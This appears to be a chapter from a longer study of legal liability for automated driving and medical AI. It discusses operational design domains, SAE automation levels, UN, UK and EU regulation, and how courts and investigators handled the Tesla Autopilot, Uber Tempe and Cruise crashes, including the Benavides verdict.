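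The developer's own tests are better evidence than either argument. Checking the highest softmax probability takes almost no computation, and a company can test the check on recorded drives without putting anyone at risk. If the tests showed that the alarm missed most unfamiliar scenes and often triggered braking for harmless shadows, the company had a good reason to leave it out. A company that never ran the tests doesn't know how many false alarms the check would have produced, and will have trouble persuading a court that there would have been too many.

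## Limiting where a system may be used, and who answers outside the limits

A company that can't build a reliable alarm for heavy smoke can try to keep its cars out of smoke. An automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering association's standard vocabulary for automated driving, includes weather, location, time of day and features of the road or traffic among these conditions. One of its examples is a driverless vehicle designed to operate only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. All the conditions have to hold at once, so the vehicle is outside its domain after dark, even on the base.

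Limiting where a system may be used also creates evidence of what its maker foresaw. A company that bars its self-driving cars from heavy smoke because the software may fail there can't later call that kind of failure unforeseeable. It can still argue that it dealt with the risk by keeping its cars out of smoke, or that someone else took a car where it wasn't meant to go.

### Who has to notice the boundary

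SAE sorts driving features into six levels by how much of the driving they leave to a person.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who acts when the car leaves its domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Driver | No domain applies |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Does all the driving in its domain | System | A person, when the system asks |
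| 4 | Does all the driving in its domain | System | System, by stopping safely if nobody takes over |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a typical driver could | System | No domain limits, but it stops in conditions no driver could manage |

Under SAE International's definitions, driving automation features at Levels 3 and 4 are designed to monitor their own limits and not to run outside them, while at Levels 1 and 2 the driver decides whether using the feature is appropriate. Unlike a Level 4 passenger, a Level 3 user has to take over when the feature requests it. The user may look away from the road, but still has this duty after falling asleep.

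The maker assigns the level, and according to SAE no set of tests could conclusively verify it. SAE also describes the roles as technical, not legal, so a judge can't determine liability from the table alone. But a maker that calls its system Level 4 is saying that nobody in the car needs to step in, and it will have difficulty blaming a passenger who didn't.

### Choosing the conditions and covering them with data

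The maker first has to choose conditions that someone can check. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), which covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, defines a system's boundaries as "verifiable or measurable" limits or conditions that the manufacturer sets. "Light rain" meets that standard only if the maker specifies how much rain is light. Makers don't yet share a vocabulary for describing these conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, a summary of a UN working group's plans, lists a common scheme for describing operating domains as a topic for future work.

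The maker then has to show that its training and test data cover the domain it has chosen. Suppose it limits a system to dry highways and trains the model on a million scenes of such highways in Arizona and Southern California. In January, a customer uses the system on a dry highway in Minnesota. Road salt has turned the asphalt so pale that the lane lines barely stand out, and snowbanks hide the guardrails. Any driver would call this a dry highway, but the training data may contain almost nothing like it. The same could be true of a dry highway with wildfire smoke blowing across it.

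People care whether a road is dry because wet roads are slippery. For a model that finds its lane from camera images, the contrast between the lines and the asphalt may matter more. If the training data included thousands of rainy scenes, the model may detect lanes well in the rain, but the maker still has good reason to exclude rain because braking distances are longer.

Checking conditions one at a time can miss gaps in how they combine. Suppose a coverage report shows that 20% of the million scenes were recorded at night and 10% include roadwork. A reader might expect about 20,000 scenes with both, but there could be none if the recording crews avoided roadwork after dark. The maker can look for such gaps before release with the methods an investigator would use after an accident, such as comparing the training data with a fresh sample from across the domain.

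### Detecting the boundary and getting out

Some limits are easy for a car to detect while driving. It can compare its position with a map, or use a rain sensor to detect that the road is probably wet. Heavy smoke is harder to detect. If Zoox had excluded it from its domain, the limit would have given little protection, because the cars would have had to detect the smoke to apply the limit, and the software might have failed to do so. The company would have needed another source of information, such as fire department dispatches.

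A domain monitor also cannot replace out-of-distribution detection. In Minnesota, a monitor that checks for rain and road type would raise no alarm, but a detector might. Some boundary crossings are brief. In SAE's example, a Level 3 feature that requires visible lane lines continues through a short stretch of faded ones by using a map or following the car ahead, and prompts the user to take over if the lines stay hidden for longer. An investigator would want to know how long the maker allowed the feature to run without visible lines, and why.

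At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 95 feet a second. If the user needs ten seconds to put down a phone and understand the situation before taking over, the car goes 950 feet in that time. If the system first detects a fog bank from 500 feet away, the car will enter the fog in just over five seconds unless it slows down. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, has been in force since January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). According to UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the work on vehicle rules, the regulation requires displays showing anything other than driving information to switch off when the system asks the driver to take over. That should get the driver's attention sooner, but the car may still reach the fog first, so the maker has to test the system somewhat beyond its stated domain.

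A Level 4 system has to reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may pull off the road or stop in its lane. Since a stopped car can itself be a hazard, the maker has to test the stop as thoroughly as the driving.

### Who answers inside and outside the domain

When a system at Level 3 or above fails inside its domain, the maker is probably responsible, because it chose the conditions and told people that the system could handle them. The maker is not automatically liable, since another driver may have caused the crash, and a negligence claim still requires a breach. But if the car in Minnesota drifts out of its lane, the maker gains little by showing that its training data came from Arizona. The customer could see that the highway was dry but could not see the training data, so it was the maker's job to translate the limits of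 that data into conditions the customer could recognize.

At Level 2 the driver is supposed to catch the system's errors even inside the domain. Under Regulation 171, the driver remains responsible for controlling the car throughout. The maker may still have built a system that leads drivers to stop paying attention, so the driver and the maker can both be at fault for the same crash.

When a system fails outside its domain, responsibility depends on whether the maker told the user about the limit, whether the system could have refused to run, and whether the maker should have expected such use. Suppose a driver turns on a Level 2 highway system on a city street and it fails to stop for a cyclist. If the maker had explained the limit clearly, the car couldn't tell a street from a highway, and owners rarely did this, most of the blame belongs to the driver. If the limit appeared only deep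 in the manual, the car had a map that could distinguish the two, and the company's logs showed thousands of owners doing the same thing, much of the blame belongs to the maker. Many courts can divide responsibility between the driver and the maker in intermediate cases.

A robotaxi company can rarely use this defense. Its passengers don't choose the conditions, and its software is supposed to keep the car within the permitted domain, so when a car drives into an excluded area, the company has usually failed at one of its own tasks.

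### A sentence in the manual and a check in the software

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the owner's manual reserved Autosteer for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use Autopilot on two-lane county roads, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the court left a jury to decide whether this made the design defective.

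A limit in a manual works only if the driver reads it, remembers it, recognizes when it applies and obeys it. It doesn't help the cyclist, who never saw the manual and can't make the driver follow it. Regulation 171 acknowledges that drivers tend to trust a good system more and supervise it less, to the point of mistaking it for full automation.

A software check works even if nobody remembers the limit. If a car already has a map that distinguishes highways from city streets, the system can easily check it before starting. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability, a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. A maker that could easily have enforced a limit will therefore need a good reason for only putting it in writing.

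There can be good reasons not to make a car's driving system enforce its own limits. The car may be unable to measure some conditions in time, such as a thin layer of ice. An outdated map may show a new highway as a field, and a system that suddenly switches off at 65 miles an hour can cause the crash it was meant to prevent. The last problem is mostly one of timing. A system can refuse to start outside its domain, and if it crosses the boundary while running, it can warn the driver and slow down before it switches off. For conditions it can't detect, a clear warning may be the best option.

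### UN, UK and EU rules in December 2026

Regulation 171 has been in force since September 2024. It lets the manufacturer set the boundaries of a Level 2 system, but the system must aim to prevent reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver. It also provides for an inactive mode, in which a system outside its boundaries gives no assistance.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for systems that do all the driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), makers must run audited safety management systems, show that their driving systems pose no unreasonable risk, monitor them after release and record safety-relevant data. Those recordings could help show whether a car was inside its domain when it crashed. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more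 on the maker's safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. How well the rules work will depend largely on how closely regulators examine the maker's account of the system's domain.

Draft Regulation 185, the version of the rules for countries that approve vehicles under UN regulations, is still pending, although UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30, those countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* shows that the wording of the guidance on what a system should do outside its domain was also still changing. One proposal replaces "violation"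 with "failure to meet the ODD conditions", which sounds less like misconduct.

JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* explains that each UK authorization must specify the locations and circumstances in which a feature makes the vehicle pass the legal test for self-driving. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person who could take control but is not driving while such a feature is engaged is the "user-in-charge". That person will generally be immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, until a set time after the car signals that they must take over. An "authorised self-driving entity", often the manufacturer, must make sure that the car keeps meeting the test. An injured person can claim from the car's insurer under a separate 2018 law, and the insurer can then claim against whoever was at fault.

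Most of this scheme is not yet operating. The part on permits for automated passenger services took effect on May 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). In June the government opened a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on the safety principles for deciding which vehicles to authorize. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the principles. The consultation document leaves the safety of handing control back to a person to other rules, even though responsibility shifts at that moment. The government's target for putting the whole Act into practice is 2027, according to Net Zero Compare, a website that tracks regulation.

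The EU AI Act uses broader terms that apply beyond cars. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the instructions, technical documentation, advertisements and sales statements. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behavior or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both. Their data must also account for the setting where the system is meant to work, which comes close to requiring that the training distribution match the domain.

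These duties don't apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through its vehicle approval laws. The definitions have applied since February 2025, but the duties for AI in medical devices were not due to begin until August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by another year. In late 2026 an injured patient can cite the definitions as a sensible standard, but can't yet sue over a breach of those duties.

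### A model approved for one scanner

Suppose a regulator has approved a chest X-ray model for use on adults with one manufacturer's scanner. A hospital uses that scanner on its wards but a different make in its emergency department, as Mount Sinai did in the pneumonia study. A technician sends an image from the emergency department to the model, which misses a collapsed lung.

The approval works like an operational design domain, and this limit is unusually easy to enforce because medical image files normally record the scanner's make and model. The software could check that entry and refuse images from scanners the approval doesn't cover. Refusing an image is also safer than stopping a car in traffic, at least if a radiologist is there to read it. In a small clinic at night there may be no radiologist, and a doctor might reasonably prefer an uncertain answer with a prominent warning to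 no answer.

Here too, the approval's wording can fail to match the conditions in which the system works reliably. If the scanner's manufacturer updates its image-processing software, the file may show the same make and model even though the images look different. The eye-disease models that Google researchers tested gave more varied results on an unfamiliar type of camera, so the AI system's maker has reason to expect problems. It could ask hospitals to report such updates, or check a sample of images after each one.

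If the software accepts any image and the limit appears only in the instructions, the maker and the hospital may both be at fault. A hospital that edits the file to get around a refusal is in a much weaker position. The maker's position is weaker if its sales staff demonstrated the model on the second scanner. Even without a demonstration, the maker should expect some use that regulators haven't approved, since doctors often use medical products that way and US law generally allows it.

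Medicine has no widely adopted equivalent of SAE's levels of driving automation, so a vendor can describe its model as only an aid to the radiologist while promoting it as a way to read more images with fewer radiologists. Like the driver of a Level 2 car, a doctor who must check every answer may grow inattentive. Permitted domains are even harder to define for general-purpose models, because their makers sell them for almost any task.

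### Narrow on paper, broad in the showroom

Makers usually define the domain, so they can define it to suit themselves. A company could advertise a car that drives itself nearly everywhere but restrict the system in the manual to straight, dry highways in daylight. It would collect the revenue from broad use and blame the customer for most of the crashes. SAE International acknowledges that a domain may reflect a maker's revenue potential and risk management strategy as well as the technology's limits.

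A maker can reduce its liability by setting a narrow limit on use, but this is only practical if it doesn't enforce the limit. A driving system that switches off at dusk, in drizzle and on every bend would be hard to sell, so a maker that enforces too narrow a limit loses sales, while one that only states the limit loses almost none. A court can therefore give an enforced limit more weight than a stated one, and ask a maker why it didn't enforce its limit.

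Records of actual use are the best evidence of what the maker expected. Suppose 100,000 cars each drive 5,000 miles a year with the system on, and 8% of those miles are outside the stated domain. A company that collects driving data can count those 40 million miles a year, so it can't plausibly call further use outside the domain a surprise.

Advertising also counts under the EU's definition of intended purpose, so a broad sales campaign can widen the purpose that a narrow manual describes. Regulation 171 discourages makers from promoting Level 2 systems with terms that national authorities consider misleading. The UK Act makes marketing an offense if it is likely to mislead people about whether a vehicle can drive itself.

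A maker can also avoid responsibility by setting vague limits. If the manual restricts a system to "suitable conditions" or excludes "unusual obstacles", the maker can place almost any failure outside the domain after it happens. This is as circular as inferring from a failure that the input was unfamiliar. A condition should count as a limit only if the user or the software could have checked it before the failure.

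Courts could also go too far in the other direction by treating every exclusion as an admission that the product was dangerous. Makers would then have a reason to list fewer exclusions, and drivers would know less about what their cars can't do. Many exclusions are honest, and a company may add one after learning something new, as Waymo did when it narrowed its domain after flooding. A maker is using a snow exclusion as a precaution if it prevents the system from starting in snow and checks its logs for cars that ran it anyway, but not if it puts the exclusion in the manual while advertising its cars driving smoothly through a blizzard.

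## How courts and investigators have treated Autopilot and robotaxi crashes

Much of the public record on automated-driving crashes concerns Tesla's Autopilot. Its manual reserved the steering feature for highways, but the software let drivers use it elsewhere. The record comes partly from courts and partly from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. Federal law keeps the board's accident reports out of damages suits, so a jury may hear the facts NTSB investigators collected but not the board's conclusion about the cause.

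### Two crossing trucks in Florida

On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S on a highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on when an oncoming tractor-trailer turned left across his path. The car went under the trailer at 74 miles an hour, which tore off the roof and killed him. Tesla said afterwards that neither Autopilot nor Brown had detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. The NTSB gave a more general explanation in its 2017 report, which said that Tesla had not designed the system to recognize a truck crossing the car's path, so it neither warned Brown nor braked. Emergency braking systems of the time were mostly designed to detect the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane.

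The board attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to Brown's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had let him stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's guidance warned against. It advised makers of Level 2 systems to confine them to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways to check that drivers were paying attention. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida later noted that the board sent this advice to six automakers and that Tesla did not respond. Tesla maintains that NHTSA, which can order recalls, ultimately rejected the recommendations. NHTSA had closed its investigation of the crash in January 2017 without finding a defect.

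In September 2016, four months after the Williston crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, explained how radar would help the car brake for dense objects that its cameras could not identify. His examples included "a truck crossing the road" and an alien spaceship. Tesla was therefore publicly discussing both the kind of obstacle that had killed Brown and the general problem of obstacles its vision software didn't recognize.

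On March 1, 2019, Jeremy Banner turned on Autopilot in his Model 3 on a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. About ten seconds later, the car was going 69 miles an hour when it hit a tractor-trailer crossing in front of it. The trailer sheared off the car's roof and killed Banner. The truck's driver had allegedly gone through a stop sign, according to WUWF (2025), a Florida radio station. The NTSB found that the car's vision system had not consistently detected or tracked the truck, and that the car had neither warned Banner nor braked.

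Tesla could not have foreseen the particular truck in Banner's crash, but it had known for almost three years, since Brown's death, that Autopilot could fail to stop for a truck crossing a highway while the driver wasn't watching. The strongest argument for Tesla is that the two cars used different camera systems. Brown's came from the supplier Mobileye, while Banner's was Tesla's own and had more cameras. Tesla had also changed its software after Williston and may have believed that it had dealt with crossing trucks, though it could have checked by towing a trailer across a test track.

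The NTSB's advice did not depend on how well the software recognized trucks. Banner's highway had cross traffic, so a check against a map could have kept Autopilot off it, whichever camera system the car used. The board's 2020 report on the Delray Beach crash found that Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions contributed to the crash. Tesla had told investigators that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use those systems.

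A map check might not have saved Banner, because he had turned Autopilot on only ten seconds before the crash, and drivers without any automation also hit crossing trucks. But if the check had kept Autopilot off, he would have had to steer and would probably have looked at the road more.

### How much Tesla had to know to deserve punishment

Banner's widow sued Tesla for negligence and strict liability. The trial judge let her seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that decision in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (2025).

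Florida law lets a jury punish a carmaker only if the company showed a "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". The appeals court held that the evidence did not show Tesla knew, or should have known, that its driver-assistance features were likely to cause death or great bodily injury. It called Autopilot "state-of-the-art" and said Florida law did not allow a jury to punish Tesla for leaving out technology "that it did not advertise and that did not exist".

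The word "likely" matters because foreseeing a possible crash is much less than knowing that the feature would probably kill people. Tesla could easily foresee that some inattentive driver would one day hit a crossing truck, and that might be enough foresight for ordinary negligence. The court's point about missing technology applies better to some precautions than to others, since reliable braking for crossing trucks at highway speed may not have existed in 2019, but digital maps did.

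Quinn Emanuel, Tesla's law firm in the appeal, says the trial judge wrongly relied on "aspirational statements" about Autopilot's future. The appeals court did not decide whether Autopilot was defective. Jeremy Banner's widow could still seek compensation, and the suit continued (*Tesla Autopilot Crash Lawsuit Continues in Death of Jeremy Banner*).

### A woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe

The case closest to a failure on an unfamiliar input never produced a ruling about foreseeability. On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed her. The NTSB reconstructed what the software had made of her:

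| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Staying still, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
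| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software detected her early enough but never labeled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever her label changed, the software also stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to recognize that she had been walking steadily toward the car's lane.

After the software detected the danger, it waited one second before responding. Uber had added this delay because false alarms were causing unnecessary hard braking, and it relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene, who was looking at a phone. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. When the software first labeled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 170 feet away and could have stopped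 in roughly 100 feet with hard braking.

The NTSB's timeline does not show whether the training data included people pushing bicycles at night. If it didn't, Uber could have said that the combination was new to its model. But any driver knows that people cross roads away from crosswalks, so Uber's engineers could have thought of it without statistics. The software's repeated changes of label were harder to predict in detail, but a general precaution would have covered them. The car could have slowed down for any large object moving toward its lane, however the software classified it.

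The board mainly blamed the operator's inattention, but it also blamed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The only person a court held responsible was the operator, whom Uber had hired to catch the software's mistakes. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

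### A pedestrian under the car in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Engineers hired by Cruise later found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. It had briefly detected her legs but did not keep track of them. The car then tried to pull over to the curb, which is usually the safe thing to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

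Few test plans would have included that sequence. But a person trapped under a car is a known danger of traffic accidents, and a careful human driver who has just hit somebody checks where the person is before moving the car. Cruise adopted a similar rule in its recall, changing the software so that its cars stay put after certain collisions. The company estimated that, without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 10 million miles a year would have one such crash every one to ten years on average. The estimate shows that rare failures of this kind matter to a fleet of any size, though Cruise produced it after the crash, so it isn't evidence of what the company had expected beforehand.

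The official penalties mostly concerned Cruise's disclosures rather than what its software perceived. California suspended Cruise's permits partly because, the state said, the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report in the federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. It also settled with the injured woman.

Other robotaxi injury claims have involved familiar hazards. In 2025 a San Francisco cyclist sued Waymo after a passenger opened a robotaxi's door in front of her. She alleged that the feature meant to warn passengers about approaching cyclists had failed. Because opening a car door into a cyclist's path is a well-known danger, such a case is more likely to depend on whether the warning was good enough than on whether the collision was foreseeable.

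In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation that is more relevant to distribution shift. It followed four crashes in which cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name, entered areas where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to examine whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond properly. "Reduced visibility" is a useful description of this kind of failure because it is specific enough to test but still covers conditions beyond those of a single crash.

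Tesla would struggle to call such conditions unforeseeable. According to the court in *Benavides v. Tesla*, about three and a half years before the 2019 crash in that case, Musk praised the cars' radar for its ability to "see through fog, rain, snow, and dust". Tesla began leaving radar out of its most popular models in 2021. It may have had good engineering reasons for this, since conflicting radar and camera signals can cause mistakes, but it evidently knew that visibility was a problem for cameras.

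### What the car in Key Largo detected

*Benavides* is the most fully documented of these cases. On April 25, 2019, eight weeks after Banner's death, George McGee was driving his Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was on Card Sound Road, a two-lane road that ends at a T-intersection. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

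According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car had detected the stop sign, the painted stop line, the edge of the road, the parked Tahoe and a pedestrian. It sounded no alarm and did not brake. Just over a minute before the crash, the screen had shown that cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision, with a visual alert but no stated cause. According to the owner's manual, the collision warning system monitored up to 525 feet ahead, a distance the car would have covered in just under six seconds.

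These objects were all ordinary, and the car had recognized them. The parties disagreed about why it did nothing. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, thought the likely reasons were the Tahoe's orientation, the lighting, "visual noise", the car's speed and missing information about lanes and free space. Mary Cummings, their other main expert, concluded that the car had malfunctioned. She could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently, because the systems were closely linked and it was unclear how they interacted.

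In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) said that the detections came from a "shadow mode", which collected data to develop future features and could not brake or steer. It said the car had correctly identified the Tahoe as a hazard outside its lane. Tesla said emergency braking did not activate because the company, like other carmakers in 2019, had designed it to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane.

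If that is right, the car's design caused its inaction, and Tesla's engineers could have predicted it before the company sold the car. The case is therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs. It is an example of a system not acting on useful information it had, like the Nvidia driving model that detected obstacles but planned paths into them.

### The June 2025 order

Before the trial, Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to dismiss all four of the plaintiffs' claims, and she dismissed two. One was the claim of a manufacturing defect, meaning that McGee's car departed from Tesla's intended design. The plaintiffs argued that the complexity of AI was a reason to leave the question open, but Bloom found that they had no evidence of a departure. Most people injured by an error the software learned in training will face the same problem. Every car running the same version has the same weights, so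 the error is part of the product as designed, and the injured person will usually have to challenge the design or the warnings.

She also dismissed the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented Autopilot, because Benavides Leon and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla said. The claims of defective design and inadequate warning went to trial.

Under one of Florida's tests, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect when it is used as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. The plaintiffs did not have to prove under this test that a better design was available. They challenged the design on three grounds.

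Their evidence about the operational design domain was strong. The car's navigation system could identify the type of road, and Tesla already used that information to limit speed. The car could also display Autosteer, the steering feature, as "unavailable". Cadillac already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable roads. Tesla replied that the driver of a Level 2 car decides where to use it. But Bloom noted that Tesla did not leave everything to drivers, since Autosteer would not run with a door open or the seat belt unfastened.

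The plaintiffs also criticized how the car monitored its driver. If McGee ignored repeated warnings to hold the wheel, he received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until he shifted into park and back into drive. He had 23 strikeouts in three months and took an average of two and a half minutes to restart the system. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla's system recorded all of this. Tesla could not have known that he would drop his phone at that intersection, but it had far more information about his habits than a developer normally has about how its software will fail next. Tesla later introduced week-long suspensions, which Moore thought would probably have prevented the crash.

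The third ground was the car's failure to warn or brake after detecting the obstacles. Tesla said neither system was meant to respond in this situation. Bloom found that this did not defeat the claim, because the plaintiffs were objecting to that very design.

Much of the argument about foreseeability concerned McGee's behavior. Tesla called him the sole cause of the crash. The plaintiffs answered that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that Autopilot had encouraged it. Bloom held that a jury could find both McGee and Tesla had contributed substantially, since a harm can have more than one legal cause.

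The warning claim depended on how one described the danger. Tesla argued it had no duty to warn because everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which might not be obvious to someone who had heard Tesla's claims about the system. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. McGee knew he was responsible for driving but thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would help him avoid crashes.

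Bloom also allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages, despite the *Banner* ruling four months earlier. She pointed out that *Banner* had come at an earlier stage and apparently lacked evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other makers had avoided it, and that Tesla could have done so too. The NTSB's 2017 recommendation after Williston had no legal force, but at this stage of the case it was central evidence that Tesla knew of the danger when it sold McGee his car. Tesla says that this part of the plaintiffs' argument failed at trial.

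### Which earlier crashes count as a warning

The plaintiffs also offered evidence of other Autopilot crashes. A party can generally use earlier accidents to show that a company had notice of a danger only if they were substantially similar to the one in dispute. Tesla objected that the other crashes were too different, but the court admitted the evidence, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025).

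Like the old cases about lamps and furnace covers, this rule raises the question of how to describe the accident. Tesla described a man speeding through a stop sign in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and few earlier crashes fit that description. The plaintiffs described an inattentive driver relying on Autopilot on a road it was not meant for, which makes Williston an early example. Their description fits their claims about road limits and driver monitoring better, because those precautions would apply to both crashes. It would fit a claim about braking less well, because a truck crossing a highway and a Tahoe parked beyond an intersection are different problems for the software.

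Bloom applied the similarity test to Tesla's evidence too. An expert for Tesla had tested three other 2019 cars to show that none could have avoided the crash. Bloom excluded daylight tests in which the cars approached the rear of a target at 25 miles an hour, but admitted nighttime tests in which they approached the side of a vehicle at about 60.

Hanson Bridgett adds that the court criticized the plaintiffs' lawyers for using some of Musk's statements out of context. A boast about future technology is poor evidence of what a company thought its current cars could do, so a court needs to check whether the speaker was describing future technology or current cars.

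### The verdict and Tesla's reply

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. DW reported that the jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Carrier Management (2026) splits Tesla's share of the compensation into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

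Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Its best argument was about braking. It said that no car in 2019 could have stopped in those conditions, and that making cars brake for objects outside their lane would cause more false alarms and possibly rear-end collisions. It added that an ordinary consumer would not expect a car to stop while the driver was pressing the accelerator. The tradeoff with false alarms is real, as Uber's one-second delay in Tempe also shows.

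Tesla had weaker arguments against a map-based limit. It argued that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only the Cadillac CT6 restricted it by map. Tesla considered the Cadillac a poor comparison because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Industry custom helps Tesla but, as with the tugboats' missing radios, it is not decisive. Tesla also objected that restricting Autopilot to approved roads would have reduced the data available for improving the system. That objection could count against Tesla, because the plaintiffs had argued that the company left the danger in place partly to collect such data.

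Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, and the plaintiffs' own experts accepted that he might have reached for his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. The experts argued that a person who has to steer the whole way is more likely to be looking at the road, which is plausible but can't be tested for this crash.

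In February 2026, Judge Bloom upheld the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, and Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit.

Business groups and three states backed Tesla in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one safety feature without adding others, and that manufacturers will respond by leaving such features out. This worry is reasonable when applied to the claim that the car should have braked. It is weaker against a map-based limit, which would have required Tesla to withhold a feature on unsuitable roads rather than invent a new one.

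Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages is $42.6 million, so the reduction would leave about $128 million in punitive damages and $170 million in total. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

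### What settlements keep out of the record

No company is known to have argued in court that it couldn't have foreseen its software's perception failure in any of these five crashes. Only the Delray Beach and Key Largo crashes, both involving Tesla, led to contested rulings on a maker's liability. In those cases Tesla relied on the driver's responsibility, the warnings it had given and the limits of 2019 technology. These defenses are hard to reconcile with a claim that the failure was unforeseeable, because a maker that says it warned drivers about a limitation, or deliberately left a feature out to avoid false alarms, is acknowledging that it understood the limitation.

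Companies may also avoid the plea because it is bad for business. If a robotaxi operator tells a jury that its software's behavior is unpredictable, regulators, insurers and passengers will soon repeat the statement.

But the sample is small, and settlements make it unrepresentative. Uber and Cruise settled with the people they had harmed or their families. Tesla settled another Autopilot case on the eve of trial, according to Marquette Law School, over a fatal crash in which a driver playing a game on his phone hit a concrete barrier. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the jury cleared Tesla; the driver had been drinking. Tesla refused to settle *Benavides* for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

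A company has the most reason to settle when its internal records look bad, and an injured person with a weak case may accept little or give up. The cases that reach a verdict are therefore not representative of the rest. Confidential settlements also tend to keep hazard lists, test results and training data private. Even in its long order in *Benavides*, the court relied mainly on vehicle logs, manuals and expert opinion, and made no finding about what data Tesla had used to train Autopilot.

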